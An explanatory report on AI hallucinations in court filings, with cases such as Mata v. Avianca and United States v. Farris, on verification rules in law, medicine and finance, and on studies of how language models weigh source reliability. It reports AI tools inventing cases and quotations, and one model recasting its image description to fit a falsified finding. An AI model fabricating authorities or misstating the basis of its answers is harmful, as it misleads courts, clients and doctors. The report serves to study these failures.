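In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI errors because he could find little data on how common the errors were. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. His database had listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025).

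Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

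In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of fabricated AI citations, New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Professionals therefore have to check a source's provenance against a record that the AI tool did not write.

Most entries are less dramatic, and many don't involve a lawyer. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026, when it held 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases break down as follows:

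| American cases involving a lawyer | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 587 |
| Tool recorded only as "implied" or "unidentified" | 466 |
| Tool named | 117 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model named | about 57 |
| Product sold to lawyers named | about 30 to 40 |
| Professional sanction recorded | 116 |

ChatGPT's lead says little about its accuracy compared with legal products, because far more people use it and courts usually don't identify the tool.

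An earlier analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, covered 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. It found that 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. The analysis did not compare this figure with such firms' share of all court filings, so it can't show that their lawyers make more of these errors. If they do, it may be because small firms have fewer people to check a brief and less access to paid databases.

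### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on how much lawyers use AI and how well other people catch their mistakes, as well as on how often AI makes them:

recorded cases = *F* × *e* × *d* × *r*

Here *F* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share of those filings that contain hallucinated material, *d* is the share of filings with hallucinated material in which somebody notices it, and *r* is the share of noticed cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. The error rate is *e*, but only the product of all four is known.

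The database can gain the same number of cases at very different error rates, as two invented examples show. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 documents prepared with AI, 2% contain hallucinations, somebody notices 40% of those, and half of the noticed cases reach the database. It will gain 400 cases. It will also gain 400 if lawyers file 400,000 documents, 5% contain hallucinations, somebody notices only 4% of those, and half of the noticed cases are again recorded. The error rate is two and a half times as high in the second example, and far more errors go undetected.

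The same uncertainty applies to the recent fall in cases. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert reports that the database has since recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and concludes that, all things considered, there are not that many cases.

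Part of the fall comes from delays in adding decisions to the database, though better tools are also a plausible cause. The database has grown by 1,644 cases since mid-December 2025, but the quarterly counts for 2026 total only 1,390. At least 254 of the new entries are therefore decisions from 2025 or earlier, and only some of these can date from the last two weeks of December. Since decisions can take months to reach the database, the counts for recent quarters will probably rise.

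On the other hand, Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but an increase that large suggests courts now receive many more filings prepared with AI. If so, hallucinations per such filing may have fallen by more than the case counts suggest.

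The database also over-represents errors that are easy to catch. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type up to December 2025, followed by others such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. A judge can detect an invented case by searching for it, but somebody has to read the decision to discover that a brief misstates a real one. Most of the published errors in Magesh and colleagues' audit of legal research tools were misstatements of real cases, so the number of incidents recorded in the database could fall without any change in the main problem with those tools.

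### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit case, is an example of such errors in an appeal. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, was challenging the increase in his client's sentence for leading others in a drug-trafficking scheme. A staff member uploaded lower-court documents to CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters AI product, to produce a first draft of a brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for a second brief.

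The judges became suspicious when they saw that the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were genuine. One was attributed to the official commentary on sentencing, and the other two to the court's own earlier decisions in *Washington* and *Anthony*.

The brief also misstated what those two decisions had held. It claimed that in *Washington* the court had reversed a longer sentence on similar facts, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did reverse, but only because of how the lower court had counted the participants, which was irrelevant to Farris. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he did.

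Software that compares quotations with the source text could have flagged all three false quotations in the brief in seconds. It would not have shown that *Washington* was decided the other way, but Howe could have learned that by reading the end of the decision. A link would only have confirmed that the cases exist. A citator flag would not have helped, because it shows a case's current status, and the problem was that the brief misdescribed the cases.

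Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. He said that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had not used it in this way for an appeal before. The court does not describe what the tool displayed beside its text, so we can't tell from the case whether he ignored a warning.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges wrote that lawyers must verify citations and propositions whatever tools they use, including those from trusted legal publishers.

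Some lawyers have failed to correct this kind of error even after it was pointed out. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist and removed the quotation marks, but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, another case that Vaquill AI discusses, the fake cases were removed from the document but the statements of law based on them remained. The court called this a cover-up.

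Magesh and colleagues suspected that an earlier Westlaw product did something similar. A tool that removes a bad citation should also remove the statement or mark it as unsourced.

### What professionals say about checking

Interviews can show why checking is hard, but not how often people do it. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Princeton University interviewed 17 people between March 2025 and March 2026. All of them worked or had worked in public defence, representing clients who can't afford a lawyer, and 16 were current or former public defenders.

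Participants saw a limited role for AI in legal research and wanted a person to verify its output. Most (59%) had not used AI professionally. Cost was one of the main barriers to access, and it also affects lawyers' ability to check AI output. One lawyer could not afford Westlaw and relied on Fastcase, a database that came free with membership of the state bar. Such a lawyer may be able to confirm that a case exists but lack access to KeyCite or Shepard's, which show whether it is still good law.

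Another participant said AI training courses were unhelpful because many covered the pitfalls but not how to use the tools well. The sample was small, and the researchers had trouble recruiting busy public defenders, so these answers do not represent lawyers in general.

Larger surveys usually measure whether professionals use AI rather than whether they check it. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents used AI and 75% named accuracy as a concern, according to Vaquill AI. Williams cites a 2026 survey by Axiom, a company that supplies lawyers to businesses, in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. An organisation that can't measure this is unlikely to know how many of the AI's errors its staff catch.

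CFA Institute's *AI in Finance* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey by the institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Of the respondents, 27% used generative AI to prepare research reports and 16% used it to analyse industries and companies. Respondents typically combined several tools for one task, and spreadsheets and market databases were still the most common. An analyst who already has a market database open can quickly check an AI tool's figure against it, but the survey did not cover whether analysts do this.

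A tool's usage logs are better evidence than a survey because they record which citations people open. But clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. A lawyer may open a case and miss the relevant paragraph, or never click because she looks up every citation in another database. The most useful log would show whether someone opened a source before copying the statement that cites it, and whether the statement was right.

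### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of an AI tool and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Submitting output without appropriate verification could breach the duty of competence. The opinion is advisory because each state adopts its own rules of conduct, but courts and state bars often refer to it.

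The opinion allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A firm could test a tool on questions it has already researched and use the error rate to decide how closely to check later answers. But the result would apply only to similar tasks, and the vendor may change the model without the firm noticing.

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Its statewide policy permits lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI in court papers, and says that they should not have to disclose it. The order's reason is that their existing duties already cover everything they submit.

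The stricter part is a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Under it, anyone who uses AI must review the paper carefully and make sure for themselves that none of the authorities or other material in it is invented. Signing the paper certifies that this review took place.

The certificate covers only part of what went wrong in *Farris*. The false quotations would probably count as fabricated material. The claim that *Washington* reversed a sentence misdescribes a real case, and a lawyer could read the certificate as not covering it, although older rules on frivolous arguments and honesty towards the court might. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a broader requirement from another state's rules, which call for verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

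Federal appeals courts have not settled on one approach. According to Vaquill AI, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI in every case and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit sanctioned one firm's lawyers and then required the firm to provide a certificate for two years.

New York's courts also have rules for their own judges and staff. Williams explains that these rules treat general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. The courts' technology division approves tools, but its approval means that a tool is technically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A judge could easily mistake "approved" for a judgement about accuracy. A label such as "approved for data security" would avoid this confusion.

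### Reviewing the basis of a medical recommendation

American medical law puts part of the responsibility on the tool's design. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals.

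The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the tool is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports them. Doctors should also be able to see when patient data are missing or unusual. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for tools that offer a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

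A RAG tool that links each recommendation to a guideline passage seems well suited to this test, which concerns what the tool enables a doctor to do. Doctors who can review a source may still misjudge it. In the CORA study, individual doctors found support in the passages for half of the wrong answers they saw.

If a model produces a dose from its training and then cites a guideline that agrees, the citation is unfaithful, and the guideline is not literally the "basis" of the recommendation. A regulator could accept it anyway, because the doctor can check the dose against the guideline. But a developer who describes the citations as the model's reasons would claim more than current methods can verify.

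Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users access to "source attributes" for decision support. For a recommendation drawn from published research, these include the bibliographic citation, the developer and the revision date. For a predictive model, they include its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in testing.

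In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the requirements for AI models, which it considered a burden on developers. A hospital should therefore check the final version of the rule before relying on its record system to supply the information. The rule applies to certified record systems, not to a separate website that a doctor might use. A hospital that wants the same details from another vendor can ask for them in its contract.

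### A reasonable basis for financial advice

Financial rules come closer to addressing source quality. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires them to have procedures to ensure that facts in their research reports are based on reliable information and that recommendations have a reasonable basis. The CFA Institute's code expects analysts to have a reasonable and adequate basis for a recommendation, supported by appropriate research.

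A reasonable basis requires more than a reliable source. An analyst who published the 256 Take-Two shares from the NumTrace test as the group's holding would misinform clients, even though the number came from an official filing. The reasonable-basis duty would require the analyst to establish what the number refers to.

In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI, including tools bought from another company. It has not written separate rules for AI. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people review the results.

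Those logs would help a firm trace how a wrong figure got into a report. They would be more useful if they also included the retrieved passages and the version of each filing, as Cosentino and colleagues' auditable system does. With only the prompt and the answer, an investigator could not tell whether the search had found the wrong document or the model had misread the right one.

### The European Union

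The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but generally not research tools that law firms use for their own work. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

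Neither article specifies how sources should be displayed, such as through links or highlighted passages. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that such guarantees may remain formal in legal practice, because fluent answers discourage people from questioning them and hallucinations obscure how the system reached its output. She concludes that the legal profession should use generative AI only with strong restraint. Her argument supports testing whether oversight works, but it is a weaker reason to avoid these tools altogether, since the law students in Schwarcz and colleagues' trial did better work with a RAG tool and made up about as little as students without AI.

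### Rules that require review without error rates

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and is affiliated with the University at Buffalo, argued in July 2026 that the legal rules depend on evidence nobody has produced. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. In Williams's view, existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for a few products at one point in time.

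A simple formula shows why the chance of catching an error matters as much as its frequency:

expected errors left in a brief = *n* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Here *n* is the number of citations, *f* is the share that the tool gets wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and the tool misstates 5% of them. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves an average of 0.15 per brief, or about one error in every seven briefs. A reviewer who catches half leaves an average of 0.75 per brief, but both can truthfully certify that they reviewed the brief carefully.

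The value of *c* also depends on the type of error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which Williams cites, tested software systems on legal briefs with planted errors. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but most of the citations it flagged were correct.

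For missing authorities, *c* may be close to zero, and Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot meet the duty there even in principle.

According to Williams, institutions fill this gap with procedures such as training, checklists and written policies. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. The court ordered more training. The lawyer in Brinsa's account chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. These two cases show that having a policy is poor evidence that anyone checked the output. They can't show that policies and training fail in general, because firms where these measures worked would not appear in court records.

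Some official guidance also tells organisations to measure error rates themselves. Legal aid groups, which have little money and few technical staff, would each have to repeat work that one shared test could do. Williams proposes public test sets, tools that let organisations run standard tests on their own documents, and results reported with the task, jurisdiction and product version.

Williams cites the search for relevant documents before a trial as a precedent. Courts have accepted software for this task for over a decade because its reliability is measurable. Lawyers label a sample of a fixed set of documents, and statisticians can then estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. A legal argument has no fixed set of right answers, so Williams expects the evidence for AI drafting to be harder to produce.

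### The case for leaving the duty with the professional

Howe could not learn from an error rate whether *Washington* supported his client. Even if CoCounsel misstated only one case in a hundred, the court would expect him to read the cases he relied on. Williams himself notes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

The professional also knows things that the vendor doesn't, such as which point in a case matters to the client or that a patient has kidney disease. If responsibility moved to the vendor, nobody with that knowledge would have a duty to check whether the source fits. Farris would also have had no identifiable person to answer for the brief.

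Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, because a published error rate could encourage people to check less, even on tasks the test did not cover. Opinion 512 already permits less checking after testing, so a misleading test could do more harm than no test.

None of this answers Williams's main point, which is that those who impose the duty should help to supply what people need to fulfil it. He does not propose removing the duty. His argument is weakest for checking that a cited source exists and is quoted accurately, because any lawyer with access to the source can do this without knowing the tool's error rate. It is much stronger for missing authorities and misread holdings, where a lawyer with limited time has to decide where to look. A vendor that knows its tool often misses decisions from state appeals courts could say so beside the answer.

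## Tests of how models weigh sources

Professionals can check only the sources that a tool cites. By the time they see those citations, the model has already processed several retrieved passages and, where they disagreed, based its answer on one of them. A label on the screen cannot change which passage the model used. If a model followed a marketing blog instead of a clinical guideline, a doctor would learn from a warning beside the blog that the source is weak, but not that the search had also found a better one with a different answer.

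Source discernment is a model's tendency to change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Researchers measure it by giving a model a claim, attributing the claim to different sources and recording how much the model's answer changes for each.

### How Learn2Discern works

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called Learn2Discern. Each trial has three steps:

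1. The model answers a question that has a numerical answer. This is its prior answer, *P*₁.
2. The researchers tell the model that a named news site gave the answer *C*, and ask "What do you think now?"
3. The model gives a revised answer, *P*₂.

The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, real web searches, World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion. One is about the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers produced each claim *C* by multiplying the true answer *T* by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so most claims were false. They chose 132 news sites, half of them reliable according to a score that combines several professional ratings. Both halves had equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very popular sites, so the researchers could separate the effects of reliability and popularity.

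The two main measures are:

source discernment = ρ(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, reliability of the source)

truth discernment = ρ(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, improvement), where improvement = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the largest changes always go with the highest reliability, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is reversed.

In an invented example, the true answer is 40, the model first answers 50, and a news site claims 80. The improvement is 10 − 40 = −30, because the claim is 30 further from the truth than the model's own answer. A model with good truth discernment would barely change its answer. If the site had claimed 40, the improvement would be 10 and the model should change its answer. The model doesn't see the true answer, so it has to judge whether the claim is plausible from its existing knowledge.

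### Near-chance results

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each of five models kept when it received a false claim.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
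| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. A site's popularity correlated with the answer about twice as strongly as its reliability did (0.07 against 0.03), perhaps because models learn to associate well-known names with trustworthiness. But both correlations are so weak that the site's name hardly affected the answer.

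The correlation probably understates what the models can do. In 48% of trials the model did not change its answer, and those trials can't show a preference between sources. The correlation also pools questions with answers on very different scales, so a large change may reflect the size of the numbers. A second measure avoids this scale problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and claim. The more reliable site produced the larger change in 51% to 52% of pairs, with ties counted as half. Even if half of the pairs were ties, the more reliable site would have produced the larger change in only 52% to 54% of the others.

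Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did score significantly higher on source discernment than their smaller versions, while GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. All the scores were so close to zero that none of these differences would matter to a professional.

Models also made better use of claims on subjects where their first answers were more accurate. This is a problem for RAG, because people add retrieval to supply what the model does not know.

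The scores may have been low because a remark such as "this site said 80" resembles hearsay from a user, which a model might reasonably discount whatever the site. To test this, the researchers told two of the models that they had found the claim in a web search, or showed them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed at about zero. However, the models still had only a site's name and a number, whereas a RAG tool would give them a whole passage.

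### What prompting changed

The researchers also tried four longer prompts:

- Rating the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering raised source discernment to 0.09.
- Treating the claim as evidence to combine with the first answer also raised source discernment, but the models gave up more right answers.
- Checking first whether the original answer was right helped the models to keep right answers.
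- Reasoning step by step improved two measures related to truth.

The first prompt helps to explain the failure because it had the models rate each site's reliability. Their ratings correlated with the professional score at 0.41, so they were partly accurate. The changes in the models' answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. The models therefore rated some sites wrongly and also applied their own ratings inconsistently, although the prompt instructed them to change their answers more for reliable sites.

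Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to RAG tools. They take little effort to add, but 0.09 is still a very low score. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which asking a model to assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers raised its score on a set of factual questions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Recognising a weak source and using it anyway

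The Synthetic Media Literacy Test, or SMeL Test (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), gives models whole documents instead of one-line claims. A language model wrote the documents, which describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each has a web address that matches its supposed source. In one pair, the encyclopaedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls it as $9.5 billion.

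The models had three tasks, each with a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources:

- decline to answer when the only relevant document is untrustworthy
- choose between a good source and a bad one that contradict each other
- write a summary without using facts from the bad source

The models did much better at choosing between two sources than at declining to use one. When the only relevant document was fiction or a rant, every model relied on it more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. All of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked directly. Models that reason before answering did best on all three tasks, but larger models within a family were not reliably better than smaller ones.

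The first task is the most relevant to a hospital. If a search finds only one weak document, the model will probably use it, even when told to be careful. A tool could reduce this risk by removing unsuitable documents before the model reads them.

The models also did worse on 413 pairs of real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sites wrote in similar styles. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the synthetic documents were easier to tell apart because their styles differed more. Professional sources differ little in this way, since a retracted trial report or an overruled court opinion reads much like one that still stands.

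### Newer models and stated track records

The newest model tested in Learn2Discern was GPT-5, and the newest in the SMeL Test were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested more recent models in October 2026 for *What Counts as Evidence?*. They also made the task easier in one respect by stating each source's record, so the models did not have to remember its reputation.

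In their main test, two observers disagree, one supporting answer A and the other answer B. The model learns how often each observer's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again:

effect of the record = share choosing B when B's observer has the better record − share choosing B when A's observer has it

An effect of 100 points means the model always sided with the observer who had the better record. The researchers also varied whether matching reports came from different observations or the same one. They separately asked the models which observer had the better record.

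| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the record (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but only some acted on it. Some current models can therefore weigh sources by reliability, at least when they are given the record. The test has no standard for how large the effect should be, but a better record should presumably count for something.

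Whether the evidence was independent had the most effect on GPT-5.4 and almost none on GPT-6 Sol. Lawyers and doctors need a model to account for independence, because three opinions that all quote *Casey* are not three separate reasons to believe that its standard is still law, and a guideline and a review may rest on the same trial.

Instructions had a much larger effect here than in Learn2Discern. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding a rule for weighing evidence to a structured record of the sources raised the effect of reliability by 39 and 47 points. A smaller Qwen model did not respond in the same way. Giving a model a source's status and a rule for using it might therefore work better than asking it to consider reliability in general. A developer would need to test this on the model used in the product.

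Telling a model how often a source is right does not always change how much the model relies on it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a wrong suggestion swayed four models when the prompt described its source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma's rate rose from 1.3% at the lowest stated accuracy to 58.6% at the highest, while Qwen's stayed between 26% and 28%. Gemma's response may be reasonable, because a source that is right 90% of the time usually deserves to be followed.

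In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. Merely mentioning an answer seems to have influenced the models somewhat. A tool that passes a model a retracted article with a warning attached may therefore be less safe than one that leaves the article out.

### Statistics that only look rigorous

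A source's content, like its record, can be a clue to its quality, because it may contain obvious faults. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source supported its figure with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size would normally give an interval three or four points wide.

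The researchers measured the source's influence as:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

In one case, the other figures averaged about 82% and the source gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the interval was suspicious but still settled on 52% to 55%. That is an influence of 0.82 to 0.91, where 0 means staying at the others' average and 1 means adopting the source's figure. Across the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. When the researchers showed the models only the claim and asked them to check its statistics, all six nearly always found the impossible interval, but they often missed subtler errors in the other scenarios.

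Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting models to check the numbers made them more sceptical in general rather than more discerning, because trust in valid statistics fell too. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a little more encouraging and show partial discernment. A prompt to verify the statistics cut the influence of impossible ones from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. Checking each document separately before the model combines them might work better, since the models found the clearest error when they saw the claim alone.

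### Labels that change what a model cites

Information about a source can affect which documents a model cites more than it affects the answer. In one chapter of the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026), researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral ten retrieved documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a person or by a language model, then swapped the labels and compared the citations.

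When the documents containing the answer were written by humans, 66.1% of GPT-4's citations were correct with accurate authorship labels and 60.3% with swapped ones. For Llama 3, the figure fell from 59.9% to 44.8%. All three models were more likely to cite the right document when it was labelled "Human", even if a language model had written it. The accuracy of the answers changed by less than three percentage points.

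These models are old, but the method is useful. The text of the documents stayed the same, so the change in citations came from the labels. Labels added to help users could also change which sources the model cites, so developers should retest the tool after adding them.

Source names can also influence a model's choices when it does the searching. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models choosing items such as products, hotels or papers to cite. The models chose an item that met one fewer requirement than the alternative about two-thirds of the time when the worse item came from a site they favoured and the better one came from a site they disfavoured. When the sites were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item. Hiding the source or supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference. According to *In Agents We Trust,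 but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), such preferences are stronger in larger models and vary with the context.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models the same news articles under different mastheads. One model's credibility scores for eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. But a respected masthead led the model to rate an article as credible even when its content had clear warning signs. A medical tool could make the same mistake with a poor study in a famous journal.

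A small medical test suggests that the way a finding's source is described can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, had Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came from an image-analysis tool, and in 10 of 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

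The radiologist's sentence also came in a different format, as part of the user's message, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The model's later explanations are just as worrying. In one case, it had described the diaphragm as normally curved, but after receiving the false finding it reported that the curve was lost. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have thought it came from the image.

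### Evidence strength inside medical models

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests whether models hold information about the strength of evidence without expressing it. Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 short medical claims whose supporting evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. He ran them through 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from each model's activations. He also asked the models to state the grade.

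The classifier's median AUROC was 71.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Abbas and colleagues used the same measure for their detectors of unused sources. Tayebi Arasteh calculated the AUROC for each of the four grades, comparing claims that had the grade with all the others, and averaged the results.

When the models stated a grade themselves, their median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and their grades had almost no correlation with the true ones. The classifier was right 47% of the time, but always answering "low", the most common grade, would have scored 48.5%. The AUROC is the fairer measure because a classifier can't raise it by favouring the most common grade.

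The signal in the activations was mostly about vocabulary. A program that only counted words and word fragments scored 78.9%, and adding the activations made its result worse. A classifier trained on two grading systems scored 52.0% on the third, close to guessing. It had probably learned how each source phrases its claims, which would not help a doctor judge a claim from another source.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the signal to flag weakly supported claims. The detectors that did this had a median AUROC of 69.2%, but they were right in about 71% of cases, while flagging every claim would have been right in 73%.

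The task may also have been impossible for the models. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials, and their grades depended on an automatic score for the risk of bias in each trial. The models saw only a sentence stating the finding, and a specialist could not tell from that how well the researchers had run the trial. The study therefore supports copying grades from the guidelines that assigned them rather than asking a model to grade a bare claim. It doesn't show how well a current model would grade evidence after reading the full trial report.

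### Is one score per source a fair test?

Learn2Discern gives each news site a single reliability score, but reliability depends on the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about medicines than about films. They used only general news sites to reduce the problem. Even so, a reliable newspaper has no special knowledge of Haiti's pupil–teacher ratio in 1984, so a model might reasonably give it little more weight than an unreliable one.

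This objection weakens the claim that the models failed but does not refute it. A careful newspaper is still more likely to copy a statistic correctly than a site that often publishes false stories. The objection is also not a reason for popularity to matter more than reliability.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether models apply a source's track record only to certain kinds of claim. Six models read about two villagers who forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each villager then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground had caused a summer fever.

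All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster on new river forecasts. Five of them rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them, but spiritual explanations at most 6 points higher. Part of this gap arose because the models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with, but it remained in four of the five models when spirits existed in the story.

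These models weigh a source differently depending on the claim, although not necessarily well. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever, so a gain of 18 to 30 points may be too large. A legal or medical tool could make a similar mistake by treating a respected court as an authority outside its jurisdiction, or a good trial as evidence about an outcome it did not measure.

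A fairer test for professional tools would keep the source fixed and vary the claim. Researchers could give a model a court decision that was later overruled on one point, with a note identifying that point, then ask one question about it and another about a point that still stands. The model should follow the decision only on the second question. If researchers graded the answers against a single reliability score for the whole decision, they would count one of the two correct responses as a mistake.

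## Experiments in training models to weigh sources

Many models can identify the more reliable of two sources but do not use that judgment when they answer. Developers can rank or filter documents by reliability before the model reads them, give the model a reliability score with each document, or train the model to weigh sources itself. A law firm can add ranking or scores to a tool that runs on another company's model, but it can rarely retrain that model.

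### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. In one pair, two tables might give different nationalities for the same person. The models could not rely on memory because the people did not exist. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, and measured how much this changed the models' answers:

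source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when no sources are named. If this rises to 70% when a government agency supports answer A and a social media user supports answer B, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

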